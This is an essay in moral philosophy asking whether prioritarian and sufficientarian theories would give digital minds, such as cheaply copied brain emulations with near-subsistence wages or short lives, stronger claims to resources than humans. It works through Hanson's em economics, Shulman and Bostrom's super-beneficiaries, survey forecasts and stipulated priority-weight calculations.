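# Whether priority to the worse off would favour impoverished digital minds over humans

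## Priority to the worse off, sufficiency floors and digital minds

A theory of distribution ranks ways of distributing benefits among individuals. The simplest, utilitarianism, ranks outcomes only by total welfare, where welfare is how well each life goes for the one living it. Many philosophers think this leaves out something important about people who are badly off. Prioritarianism, one alternative, holds that a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is. Sufficientarianism, another, holds that what matters most, or the only thing that matters, is that everyone has enough.

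Philosophers developed prioritarianism and sufficientarianism with human beings in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) covers only human persons, like most of the literature, and leaves even animals to future work. But computers might one day run minds whose lives can go well or badly, and some of those minds might turn resources into welfare far more efficiently than humans can. A utilitarian would then have a reason to give them nearly everything. Prioritarians and sufficientarians instead protect whoever is worst off, human or not. Their views seem to put humans ahead of these efficient minds, which would have more welfare, but could also favour digital minds over humans, since vast numbers of cheaply made digital copies could be worse off than any human.

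### Digital minds, copies and ems

A digital mind is a computer system capable of subjective experience, as defined in *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025). Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 researchers, forecasters and other specialists, whose median estimate was a 90% probability that such minds are possible in principle, though the sample probably leaned towards people who take the idea seriously. Software is easy to duplicate, so digital minds could multiply in a way that humans cannot. A copy is a digital mind that is made by duplicating another and then has its own experiences. *The Age of Em*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2016), is a long forecast about one type of digital mind, the brain emulation or "em". An em is software that mimics the signals in a particular human brain closely enough to share that person's habits of thought. An employer could train one em for a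 job and then copy it a million times.

This discussion assumes that some digital minds have welfare and that their welfare matters morally. Nobody knows whether any existing system has such welfare. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which combines many theories of consciousness with expert judgements about particular systems, finds that the evidence weighs against consciousness in the language models of 2024, but not decisively. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of their architecture. Mustafa Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, flatly denies that AIs feel anything. The argument about distribution is conditional on digital minds having welfare that matters, so it holds even if the sceptics are right about today's systems. There is also no scale for measuring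 a digital mind's welfare, so the worked examples here and later use stipulated numbers.

### How priority works

Derek Parfit gave prioritarianism its best-known statement in the 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." Unlike egalitarians, who object to the gap between people, prioritarians care about how badly off someone is in absolute terms, and would care just as much if nobody else were better off. Parfit compares this to altitude. People high on a mountain struggle to breathe, and they would struggle just as much if there were nobody below them.

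Richard Arneson illustrates the intuition behind priority to the worse off with an example in *Prioritarianism*. Dolores has been homeless on and off for much of her life, is mentally ill, and is bad at turning what she gets into a better life. Felicity is rich, loved and successful, owns around 100 yachts, and would still be delighted by another. Dolores's lifetime welfare is 800 and Felicity's is 10,000. Someone can give a bowl of gelato to either of them, and it would add 1 unit of welfare for Dolores or 3 for Felicity. A utilitarian would give it to Felicity, but Arneson thinks it should go to Dolores. At that point he appeals only to the reader's reaction and gives no deeper argument.

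The formal version replaces the utilitarian sum with a sum of adjusted welfare levels. For individuals with welfare *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on up to *w*ₙ, the two theories score an outcome as follows:

- Utilitarianism: *V* = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ
- Prioritarianism: *V* = *f*(*w*₁) + *f*(*w*₂) + … + *f*(*w*ₙ)

The function *f* is increasing, so extra welfare always makes an outcome better. It is also strictly concave, so each further unit of welfare adds less value than the one before. The slope of *f* at a given level of welfare is the priority weight, the moral value of one more unit for someone at that level. The strength of an individual's claim to a small benefit is the gain in welfare multiplied by the priority weight. The formula compares only outcomes that contain the same individuals, and *w* stands for welfare over a whole life. Both points matter once minds can multiply quickly and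 live briefly.

Taking *f* to be the natural logarithm gives a convenient weight of 1/*w*. Someone with twice the welfare then has half the weight. Dolores's claim to the gelato is 1/800, or 0.00125, and Felicity's is 3/10,000, or 0.0003, so Dolores wins by about four to one. (A weight of 1/*w* makes sense only for welfare above zero. A life of net suffering needs a different function.)

The priority view does not require the weight 1/*w*. Parfit explicitly left the amount of priority to judgement, and held that a large enough benefit to the better off can outweigh a small one to the worse off. Welfare economists often use a family of functions in which the weight is 1/*w*ᵖ and *p* sets the strength of the priority. *Eigenism* (2026), a proposal for an ethics covering humans and AI, adopts the same family for its prioritarian variant. Setting *p* at 0 gives utilitarianism, setting it at 1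 gives the weight 1/*w*, and higher values give still more priority to the worse off.

Utilitarians have a different reason to help the poor. Money usually does more good for a poor person than for a millionaire, so moving resources downwards tends to raise total welfare. Parfit pointed out that this is an empirical generalisation with exceptions. Felicity is one, and a digital mind that converted resources into welfare at a superhuman rate would be a much bigger one. The ordinary utilitarian case for sharing with humans would then fail. The prioritarian view that benefits matter less the better off the recipient is would still hold, because it is a moral claim about welfare itself.

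### Sufficiency and anonymity

Sufficientarians set a sufficiency floor, the level of welfare that counts as enough. Philosophers including Harry Frankfurt and Roger Crisp have developed the idea. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, raising people below the floor takes absolute priority over benefiting people above it, and once everyone affected is above it, only total welfare matters. On this view, Dolores should get the gelato if she is below the floor and Felicity is above it, however much more Felicity would enjoy it. If both are above it, there is no special reason to favour Dolores, even though she remains far worse off.

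In their standard forms, all three theories satisfy anonymity, the condition that swapping who has which welfare level does not change the value of an outcome. Suppose that in one outcome a human has a welfare level of 50 and a digital mind has 5,000, and in another the levels are swapped. If anonymity covers both the human and the digital mind, the two outcomes are equally good because they contain the same welfare levels.

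Extending anonymity from humans to digital minds is a substantive step that someone could reject. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses a principle that supports it in some cases, which is that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on neurons and the other on silicon. This principle covers a faithful emulation of a human brain quite well, but it helps less with a digital mind unlike any human, whose functions and experience also differ. The argument about poor digital minds requires only that a unit of their welfare counts as much as a unit of human welfare at the same level.

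### The utility monster, and the human who beats it

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a creature that gains enormously more from any sacrifice than others lose by making it. Utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. Nozick considered this a problem for the theory, and for decades the monster was mainly a classroom objection.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could make the utility monster real. They find that name insulting to beings that might exist, so they use "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving welfare from resources. They list nine routes to that status. A fast enough computer could give a digital mind thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. Designers could remove the boredom and tolerance that dull human pleasures. Digital minds could also be very cheap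 to run. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds running for a year, each unit of energy would support 120 times as much life, and anyone rationing energy would have a strong argument for favouring the digital minds.

On Shulman and Bostrom's account, simple utilitarianism then implies that humans should hand over all their resources and be left to perish once they are no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom do not recommend this, and suggest compromises under which humans keep a small share of a vastly larger economy. The fear that someone might act on the simple version is now part of public debate about AI. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, treats utilitarian beliefs inside AI companies as a threat to human survival for this reason. It criticises total utilitarianism, the doctrine that only the sum of welfare matters,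 so a theory that also gives weight to distribution can look like the obvious solution.

For example, suppose one unit of resource could go either to a human at welfare 50, who would gain 1 unit of welfare from it, or to a super-beneficiary at welfare 5,000, who would gain 20. A utilitarian would give it to the super-beneficiary. With a priority weight of 1/*w*, the human's claim is 1 × 1/50, or 0.02, and the super-beneficiary's is 20 × 1/5,000, or 0.004. The human's claim is five times as strong, so the human gets the resource. This weight in effect compares proportional gains in welfare, which are 2% for the human and 0.4% for the super-beneficiary.

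If the conversion rates stayed fixed and the super-beneficiary stayed at 5,000, the human would keep the stronger claim to each further unit until reaching a welfare of 250, five times the starting level. With a sufficiency floor, the result depends on where the floor is set. If it is set at 100, the human is below it and the super-beneficiary is far above, so the human gets the unit whether the super-beneficiary would gain 20 from it or 20 million. If it is set at 40, both already have enough, and the super-beneficiary gets the unit under the version described above.

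Priority weights also have to be steep enough to do the job. Here is how the claims compare at several strengths, with Dolores and Felicity alongside:

| Priority weight | Dolores against Felicity | Human against super-beneficiary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (utilitarianism) | 1 to 3 | 1 to 20 |
| 1/√*w* | 1.2 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| 1/*w* | 4.2 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 1/*w*² | 52 to 1 | 500 to 1 |

The weights in the second row are in the proportion given by a square-root function, a common textbook choice. They are enough to give the gelato to Dolores, but they still give the resource to the super-beneficiary. Siding with Dolores therefore doesn't commit a reader to siding with the human. In this example, the human comes out ahead only when *p* is above roughly 0.65.

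Even a weight of 1/*w* protects the human only to a degree. A super-beneficiary at a welfare level of 5,000 would have as strong a claim to the resource as the human if it gained 100 units of welfare from it instead of 20, and a stronger claim if it gained more. In a paper for *Synthese*, Luca Stroppa addresses a more extreme version of this worry, that for any population there is a better one consisting of a single utility monster. The logarithm does not rule this out, because it rises without limit as welfare increases. Stroppa defends a prioritarian function that approaches but never reaches an upper limit, so one individual's welfare, however high, can never add more than a fixed amount to a population's value.

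If the priority given to the worse off is steep enough, or the sufficiency floor high enough, humans seem protected from the claims of beings who are already very well off. Richard Yetter Chappell's *Negative Utility Monsters* suggests that people may reject Nozick's utility monster because they balk at harming others to make a comfortable creature more comfortable. Chappell instead imagines a monster that lives in immense suffering. A resource that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare this monster a year of torturous agony. Chappell finds it very plausible that a large stock of unowned resources should all go to this one creature. Like Nozick's monster, it gains far more from resources than humans do, but it is also the worst off, so a prioritarian has even more reason than a utilitarian to help it.

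Super-beneficiaries could be worse off than humans, because the definition specifies how much welfare a being would get from resources, not how much it has. Hanson expects most ems to work for wages near subsistence, the bare cost of keeping them running. Their low income might mean low welfare, though it does not have to. In the earlier example, the human received the unit of resource because the human was at 50 and the digital mind was at 5,000. Under anonymity, it made no difference which of the two was human, so the same reasoning could favour digital minds if they were the worse off.

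## Why digital minds might be worse off than humans

### How copying lowers wages

Hanson expects ems to be poor because an economy could add em workers much faster than human ones. Raising and training a human worker takes about two decades, while a copy of a trained em could start work as soon as there was hardware to run it. Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994), which calls ems "uploads", sets out the consequences. Its main example is an emulated contract lawyer deciding whether to let someone copy her.

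The original would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy would start with none of them. Hanson assumes she doesn't care whether there are more people like her, so she asks only whether the copy would find its life worth living. She agrees to be copied if a contract lawyer's wage would cover some minimum standard of living. She might agree even if the copy had to borrow the price of its brain and body, as long as the wage was high enough to repay the loan. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, so she keeps agreeing until the wage has fallen to her minimum.

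Even if most ems refused to reason this way, Hanson argues that a few willing ones could bring down wages across the profession, provided there were enough of them to prevent collusion. The wage would fall to about the lowest that any capable em would accept. Many existing lawyers would lose their jobs even though there would be more lawyers overall, and a large share of those still working would be copies of the same person.

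To illustrate how far the wage could fall, suppose clients spend $100 million a year on contract lawyers, however many there are, and all the lawyers do equally good work. With 1,000 lawyers, each earns $100,000. Running an em costs $1,000 a year, and one em will agree to be copied as long as each copy earns at least $1,100. Her copies keep entering the market until there are about 91,000 lawyers earning $1,100 each. A human lawyer who needs $20,000 a year to live would have to leave the profession once there were more than 5,000 lawyers.

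Hanson reached the same conclusion in *The Age of Em*, where he predicts that competition will push wages down to near the full cost of the hardware that runs an em's brain. An employer could copy a brilliant em as easily as a mediocre one, so most of the extra pay that clever or healthy workers get today would disappear.

It matters how far above subsistence the wage would be. In *Book review*, Bayesian Investor asked whether Hanson meant 50% or 1%, and guessed 50%. A commenter under the review, evidently Hanson, concedes that the book should have been clearer and says the wage would typically be 10% above subsistence, with some variation between individuals. In the example above, that would leave each copy $100 a year after paying for its hardware.

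Even so, Hanson did not predict in 1994 that ems would become as poor as possible. He expected that, over many rounds of copying, competition would favour ems that spent money only on what made them more productive in the long run. Ems that copied themselves recklessly would become numerous for a while, but would then lose ground to ems that invested more carefully. Some leisure could survive, because a rested worker may do better work, but comforts that did not improve productivity would tend to disappear.

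### Why humans might stay rich

Human wages would fall too, since ems could do nearly every job for less, but humans could own land, shares and the hardware that ems run on. Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan (2011) sums up the forecast in a blog post as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". The economist Julian Simon thought that larger populations make people richer by producing more ideas. Thomas Malthus argued that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. In this forecast, humans live off what they own in a booming economy, while digital workers have only their near-subsistence wages.

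In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson says that all humans would have to retire quickly, but that as a group they would be rich and get richer fast. Hanson's 1994 essay discusses taxing uploads to compensate humans who lose out. He admits in a footnote that, if each copy is counted separately, this would be "a tax on the poor, paid to the relatively rich".

Humans could be rich as a group while many individuals were destitute. *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on advanced AI, describes a possible future in which most humans are "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings". *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's notes on that chapter, calls this outcome possible but not especially likely, since humans would do well if they owned some capital, kept others from taking it and did not multiply too fast. But as Shulman and Bostrom point out, a wage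 that covers a machine's running costs may be too low for a human to survive on. An unemployed human without savings or state support would be worse off than an em earning just enough to keep running. So the claim that digital minds would be poorer than humans applies only to humans who have assets or some other source of support.

### What the forecast assumes

Hanson states two of the assumptions in *The Age of Em*: enough ems are willing to be copied to fill new jobs, and ems have not organised to avoid competing with each other. The second assumption could fail in some trades. In the 1994 essay, Hanson suggests that a family of copies with expensive training might jointly limit its numbers, much as a software company charges more for its product than it costs to make another copy. Wages for that skill would then stay well above subsistence until a rival family learned it.

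The first assumption initially seems weak, because few people today who would make productive ems would work for a subsistence wage. Hanson replies that values will change. Lineages that accept low wages will multiply, and copies inherit values much more reliably than children do from their parents. Lenders would speed this up by looking for capable people with unusual or pliable values, who would be most likely to repay. The population would soon consist mostly of copies of the few people most willing to live on very little.

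The forecast also assumes that nobody effectively limits copying. Hanson recognised that voters might demand a ban, but expected that without a world government or strong international agreements, some country would go ahead anyway. The forecast further assumes that emulated humans are the cheapest way to get human-level work done. In his 1994 essay, Hanson starts from the premise that designing a human-level intelligence from scratch will be harder than copying a brain, and says that the upload era could end once human-level AI became available at a competitive cost.

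We can predict low income from these assumptions with some confidence, since the argument is mostly ordinary economics applied to workers whom employers can duplicate. The workers' welfare is much harder to predict.

### Whether poor ems would suffer

Poverty is bad for humans largely because food, medicine, warmth and safety cost money. An em would need electricity, cooling and hardware. In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes, Hanson says that poor ems would work much of the time but need not experience hunger, pain, sickness or sudden death. Most of their jobs would be at least modestly challenging, and they could have excellent entertainment in their free time and a comfortable retirement. They would also avoid much of the shame of being poor in a rich society, because most ems around them would be poor too.

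Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to escape disease, ageing and pollution, and to pay less for virtual goods than humans pay for physical ones. Bayesian Investor thinks most ems in Hanson's scenario would be comfortable enough that it would be odd to treat them as deserving charity. On one plausible measure, they would be rich compared with people today, but with high living expenses.

Competition could remove some of these comforts. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, a commenter whom others address as Robin says that ems' surroundings would look luxurious to us. Another replies that any em distracted by luxury would lose out to one that cared only about its job. The first commenter answers that pleasant surroundings need not be distracting. That seems right for scenery, but less so for things that take time, such as friendship or a long holiday. An hour with friends uses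 as much hardware as an hour of work, and the em has to pay for both.

Caplan's main objection is that employers could create the suffering that ems would otherwise escape. Ordinary employers avoid hurting their workers because the workers would quit. But if an em could not quit, its owner could threaten it with pain or deletion. Caplan points out that Stalinist Russia and Nazi Germany used pain freely on forced labourers, for whom the penalty for quitting was death. Even Stalin's nuclear scientists, who did extremely skilled work, feared execution if they failed.

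Hanson replies, in a passage quoted by Caplan (2016), that some ems might be slaves but there is no good reason to expect most of them to be. Most people in history were not slaves, even when competition was strong, and forced labourers under Stalin and Hitler were not known for high productivity. In *Oarsman Pay Parable*, Hanson adds that owners beat artisan and household slaves less than field slaves and paid them more, and that some of these artisan and household slaves eventually bought their freedom. He attributes the difference to the complexity of the work. If ems mostly did complex jobs, their owners would have a similar reason to treat them well.

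Caplan also thinks owners would copy the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life, because a docile slave is more profitable than one the owner has to frighten into working. He predicts that most ems would be "effectively slaves with little human personality", since most people would not regard them as human and the law would follow public opinion. Caplan (2016) expects people to treat ems worse than other mammals, and more like characters in a video game. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson reports that he read up on the economics of slavery and found no support for these predictions.

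Caplan's two objections are in tension. If owners can find workers who obey without complaint, they have little reason to torture anyone. Docile ems might be unfree and still feel fine most of the time. Owners would need threats mainly if they wanted the skills of people who resented the work. How often that would happen depends on whose brains they chose to copy. Hanson, in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, quotes Caplan as saying that the whole analysis depends on this choice and that there is no standard academic theory of it. Caplan seems right about that, which is a reason to doubt confident predictions of either misery or comfort.

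Rare abuses could still matter a great deal under theories that focus on the worst off. In a 1994 essay, Hanson warns that a thief who stole one copy of an upload might make millions more and torture them into working. Torturing an upload would leave no physical evidence. A few such cases could produce more victims than there are people in most countries, even if the typical upload was doing well.

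### Ems that accept hard lives

Hanson argues that as wages fell, the ems that multiplied would be those that "value life even when life is hard". He concludes that falling wealth per copy would not be bad from the ems' point of view, because by allowing the copies they would have shown that they preferred many poorer versions of themselves to one richer one, just as parents give up some wealth to have children.

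If the ems are right about their own lives, this argument shows only that those lives are worth living. They could still be much worse than the lives of the humans who own the hardware. For a prioritarian, priority depends on how high a being's welfare is, and a being can be glad to exist at almost any level above zero.

It is also unclear how much to trust the preferences of people whom lenders picked for their willingness to accept little. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for desires that shrink to fit bad circumstances, and many doubt that satisfying such desires makes someone well off. An em's case is slightly different, because the em may have been content with little long before anyone copied it. But lenders would still be selecting for willingness to work for low pay, and someone could be willing out of ambition, a sense of duty or a fear of death without enjoying the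 work.

Hanson tries to reassure readers by noting that nearly all animals, nearly all humans until a few centuries ago, and a billion people today have lived near subsistence. Caplan replies that a middle-class parent would be horrified to hear that their child was going to live that way. The parent's reaction is partly about hunger and disease, which ems could avoid, but it may also be about having few choices and no security, which ems might still face.

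*Superintelligence 18* lists Bostrom's considerations about whether emulations would be happy working all the time. Owners would probably favour people who like work, happiness might make workers more productive, and some current causes of unhappiness, such as injury, would be absent. Bostrom does not reach a firm conclusion. The evidence about emulations alone shows only that low welfare is a serious possibility.

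### Minds that are cheap to satisfy

An em would start out with the emotions and needs of the human whose brain it copies, but a digital mind designed from scratch could have very different ones. Shulman and Bostrom note that if welfare consists in getting what one wants, a designer could create minds with preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. Such a mind could have everything it wanted without owning anything.

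Many philosophers would deny that a digital mind was living well just because its strange desires were satisfied. Some versions of the preference theory exclude unreasonable desires, the usual example being an obsession with counting the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. Shulman and Bostrom answer that designers would not need to give digital minds strange desires. People want pleasure, love, knowledge, friendship and achievement, and a virtual world could offer close equivalents at low cost.

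Designers might also improve on the human balance of pleasure and pain. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution had more reason to produce intense pain than intense pleasure, because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a few seconds in a fire, while no single meal or mating gains it nearly as much. An engineered mind could have pleasures as good as the worst torments are bad. But someone could also engineer a mind to suffer beyond the human range, deliberately or by mistake.

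Low income would have no fixed effect on the welfare of designed minds. A company that knew how to make them content could do so for almost nothing, and it might have a reason to if contented minds worked better. If contentment made no difference to their work, the company might never check whether they were content.

### Short lives

Even a contented digital mind could be badly off if its life was short enough. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to produce very short lives, because whoever deletes an old digital mind can immediately run the newest edition on the same hardware, whereas replacing a human requires a nine-month pregnancy and then raising the child. If companies treated digital minds as they now treat software, there could be huge numbers of minds that were psychologically mature, only recently created and about to be erased. Each could have lived for a very long time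 if someone had paid to keep running it.

Shulman and Bostrom give two reasons why short lives could be a grave harm to digital minds. Dying young may be a large deprivation for a being that could have lived long, and it may be especially unfair when others live long lives. That would give these minds a strong claim to resources that extend their lives. Death may also be bad in itself, apart from the life it cuts off, in which case rapid turnover would be worse because it involves more deaths for every year of life lived.

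In the MIT IDE interview, Hanson predicts that most ems will be "spurs", copies that last only a few hours before they end or retire. Other ems would work for up to about a subjective century and then retire to a slower speed. Shulman and Bostrom cite Hanson's estimate that an em's hardware cost rises roughly in line with its speed, so a retired em running a thousand times slower might cost about a thousandth as much to run.

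A fast digital mind's life can also be short on the calendar but long in subjective time. Hanson expects ems typically to run at about 1,000 times human speed, so a century-long career would take about five calendar weeks. Shulman and Bostrom argue that subjective time is the right measure of how much someone gains from living longer. By that measure, such an em has had a longer life than most humans, but a spur that ends after one subjective afternoon has had a much shorter one.

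It is less clear that ending a spur would be like killing someone. In the 1994 essay, Hanson expects ems to evolve to see it as little worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much, because only the experiences since the last copying would be lost. Shulman and Bostrom note that a nearly exact copy may be a new person or another instance of the same one. If it is the same person, deleting a spur after an afternoon removes only that afternoon from a long life, but if it is a new person, it has lived only for that afternoon and remembers someone else's childhood.

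The table below compares several lives using hypothetical numbers. One unit is the welfare a typical human gains in a year, and each copy counts as a separate individual.

| Life | Welfare per subjective year | Subjective years | Lifetime welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human living on investments | 1 | 80 | 80 |
| Em with a comfortable career | 0.9 | 100 | 90 |
| Em with a joyless career | 0.1 | 100 | 10 |
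| Designed mind, content and long-lived | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Designed mind, content and erased after a week | 10 | 1/52 | 0.19 |

All four digital minds could have the same income, 10% above the cost of running them, yet two of them have better lives than the human. The worst off is the one that is erased after a week, although it feels ten times better than the human while it exists. It ranks last because the prioritarian formula normally measures welfare over a whole life. If only welfare at a particular moment mattered, it would rank level with the long-lived designed mind, and the joyless em would be the worst off.

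### What forecasters expect

Caviola and Saad conducted their survey in February and March 2025. They asked respondents to suppose that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to estimate how quickly the collective "welfare capacity" of digital minds would then grow, meaning how much all these minds together could benefit or suffer. The median estimates were that digital minds would match the capacity of a thousand humans after one year, a million after two, a billion after five and a trillion after ten. A few respondents expected much slower growth, so the average estimate for a billion was 89 years, even excluding those who answered "never".

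Caviola and Saad also asked whether the total welfare of all digital minds would be positive or negative ten years after the first one appeared. The scale ran from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), with 4 as roughly neutral. Among the 52 people who answered, the median was 5 and the average was 4.4, and 20% expected a negative total. Optimists thought developers might design minds to be happy, or that happy minds would be more productive. Pessimists expected people to treat digital minds as tools, and some worried that training might involve suffering.

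Digital minds could have positive total welfare and still be worse off than humans, since even a billion lives barely worth living would add up to a positive total. The survey had no question comparing the typical digital mind with the typical human, so nearly every digital mind could be worse off even if the optimistic median answer is correct.

Respondents' median estimate was that minds with more than 1,000 times a human's welfare capacity would account for 7.5% of total digital welfare after ten years, which is closer to Hanson's crowd of workers than to Nozick's single monster. One reason for the low estimate was that developers might prefer many smaller systems that are cheaper and easier to manage.

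In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, counted likely individuals instead of welfare capacity. He included AI systems that display enough of five observable traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an environment, the ability to learn, and flexible intelligence. This approach avoids the question of which systems would be conscious, so the count could include systems that feel nothing.

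Shiller's first method was to estimate how many people or organisations would adopt each possible use of digital minds, such as virtual friends, robot pets, game characters and artificial employees. The median totals were 4.8 million digital minds in 2030, 253 million in 2035 and 1.34 billion in 2050. The mean for 2050 was much higher, at 12.1 billion, because it includes unlikely scenarios with enormous populations.

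The second method estimated the number of digital minds from computing power. In Shiller's moderate scenario for 2045, the world's AI chips can perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations a second. If 0.01% of that capacity goes to digital minds, it could support about 2.2 billion minds that each need as much computing power as a small language model. If each mind needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common estimate for a human brain, it could support only about 3 million. Because the two estimates differ by a factor of about 700, the method mainly shows that large populations are feasible.

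Shiller adds that the most common kinds of digital minds will probably not have robust, continuous lives. In the model, a virtual friend is active for six hours a week, or about 13 days a year. Over ten years it would have around four months of experience, if it had any. Many digital minds could therefore have subjectively short lives even if nobody deleted them.

### From ems to today's AI systems

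Hanson's argument is about emulated humans, but the experts Caviola and Saad surveyed did not expect those to come first. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system and a 15% chance that it would be a brain simulation. The experts thought brain simulations were more likely to be capable of experience in principle, with a median estimate of 88% against 70% for machine learning. But companies are investing far more in machine learning, and past brain-simulation projects have fallen short of their goals.

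The copying part of Hanson's argument applies well to AI models. A company that sells access to a model has a reason to run another instance whenever customers will pay more than the hardware costs. Competition between companies then pushes the price down towards that cost, just as competition between copies pushes down the lawyer's wage.

Hanson's account of wages applies less well to current AI systems. An em in his scenario earns money, takes out loans and decides whether to allow another copy, but a current AI system does none of this. The company pays for the hardware and keeps the revenue, so the system has no income to compare with a human's. It is poorer than an em in the sense that it owns nothing, but we can infer very little about its welfare from that, if it has any welfare. AI systems also aren't made from human volunteers who could be selected for docility or a love of work.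 Developers shape their behaviour through training, and nobody knows whether a system trained to sound cheerful about its work would enjoy it.

An em would presumably miss sleep, friends and variety, because the person it copies would. We have no similar basis for guessing what a language model would miss. It is also unclear what would count as deleting one, since ending a conversation stops one running process but leaves the model intact. Shiller notes that one model on one cluster of chips might act as a hundred different virtual friends, and chooses to count each friend as an individual. Counting the model instead would give one long-lived individual rather than a hundred intermittent ones.

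A digital workforce might also contain few minds. Shiller contrasts *The Age of Em*, where workers have minds much like ours, with a future in which specialised tools do most of the work and show little personality or agency. Companies would have good reasons to prefer the tools, such as not wanting to sell products that look like slaves. In that case, the systems that did the most work could be the least likely to have minds, and their poverty would not be a concern.

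### When poverty would mean a worse life

Digital minds would predictably be poorer than most humans if owners could keep adding copies until another one earned no more than it cost, if the minds had no assets or guaranteed support, and if humans kept most of the capital. The survey offers some reason to expect that digital minds would lack assets or guaranteed support. Respondents thought the public might moderately support basic protections from harm within a decade of the first digital mind, but expected only limited support for full civil rights.

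Poverty alone would not give these minds low welfare, but they might also have humanlike needs that take up expensive hardware time, such as rest and friendship, and work for people who gain nothing by meeting those needs. This is more likely for ems than for designed minds, since ems would begin with human needs. Designed minds could also have low welfare if nobody knew how to tell whether they were suffering.

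Short lives are the more predictable way for digital minds to end up worse off than humans. They don't depend on cruelty, or on any theory about which humans would be emulated. Companies would only need to find it cheaper to replace a mind than to keep it running. But to conclude that these minds would be worse off, we must also assume that each copy is a separate individual and that welfare over a whole life is what counts. Someone who rejects either assumption could accept all of Hanson's economic forecast and still think that most digital minds would have good lives.

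## How priority weights would divide resources between humans and poor copies

A poor copy could be worse off than a human and still gain more welfare from each unit of resource, in which case priority to the worse off strengthens its claim to human resources, at least at first. The super-beneficiary in the earlier example also gained more from each unit, but it was already so well off that the unit went to the human under a weight of 1/*w*. A second calculation, of how far the transfers should go, gives less one-sided results.

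### Who gets the next unit

On a prioritarian view, a unit of resource does the most good when it goes to whoever has the strongest claim to it. The strength of a claim is the recipient's priority weight multiplied by the welfare they would gain from the unit.

Public-finance economists apply the same test to income. The textbook chapter *Social Welfare and the Distribution of Income* calls the product the "social marginal utility of income".

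Suppose a human with a lifetime welfare of 50 would gain 1 from the next unit of resources, and a copy with a lifetime welfare of 5 would gain 10. These numbers, like those in the examples below, are stipulated. For utilitarians, the copy's claim is ten times as strong. With a weight of 1/*w*, where *w* is lifetime welfare, the copy's claim is 10 × 1/5, or 2, and the human's is 1 × 1/50, or 0.02. The copy's claim is now a hundred times as strong, with one factor of ten coming from its efficiency and the other from its low welfare.

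Other strengths of priority change only the second factor. *Prioritarianism and Climate Change* (Adler and Treich, 2015) uses the same family of weights, 1/*w*ᵖ, and shows that if one individual has *K* times the welfare of another, a small gain in welfare matters *K*ᵖ times as much for the one who is worse off. The human has ten times the copy's welfare, so the copy's priority factor is about 3 when *p* is ½, 10 when *p* is 1 and 100 when *p* is 2. Multiplying by the copy's tenfold efficiency makes its claim about 32, 100 or 1,000 times as strong as the human's.

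Readers can roughly estimate their own *p* by leaving efficiency aside and asking how many units of welfare for someone at welfare level 50 would be worth as much as one unit for someone at level 5. An answer of three implies a *p* of about ½, ten implies 1 and a hundred implies 2. *Prioritarianism in Practice* (Adler and Norheim 2022) describes a range from almost no priority to nearly absolute priority for the worst off, and no value in that range would give this unit to the human.

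Very short lives produce much larger ratios. In the earlier table of lives, the contented mind that its owner erased after a week had a lifetime welfare of 0.19, and the human had 80. With a weight of 1/*w*, a unit of welfare matters about 416 times as much for the erased mind as for the human. An extra hour of life would also give the erased mind ten times as much welfare as it would give the human, so its claim to that hour would be more than 4,000 times as strong.

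### The cost of living

The copy's tenfold efficiency needs some defence. Several of Shulman and Bostrom's nine routes to super-beneficiary status work only on a particular theory of welfare. Unusually strong preferences, for instance, make no difference if welfare consists only of pleasure. A low cost of living, by contrast, matters on almost any view that gives digital minds moral status and takes costs into account.

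In their energy example, the energy that supports one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. If a month is equally good for all of them, the digital minds get 120 times as much welfare from that energy. They would keep an advantage even if their lives were much worse than the human's. The joyless em in the earlier table gained only a tenth as much welfare per year as a typical human, but if it used 1/120 as much energy, it would still get 12 times as much welfare from each unit.

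A factor of ten therefore doesn't require an extraordinary mind. Caviola and Saad's respondents gave reasons to doubt that minds with more than 1,000 times a human's welfare capacity would appear soon after the first digital mind. They said that building such minds seemed to require further breakthroughs and that developers would have little commercial reason to try. Those doubts hardly apply to a mind with ordinary capacities that is cheap to run. But nobody has measured the running cost of a digital mind, and the figure of 120 is only an illustration.

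Shulman and Bostrom's example combines how few resources each mind needs with how many minds there are. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to a similar combination elsewhere in their paper. Super-beneficiaries are supposed to be individuals, but one of Shulman and Bostrom's reasons for expecting them is that digital minds could greatly outnumber humans. A large group can have a stronger combined claim than one human even if no single member does.

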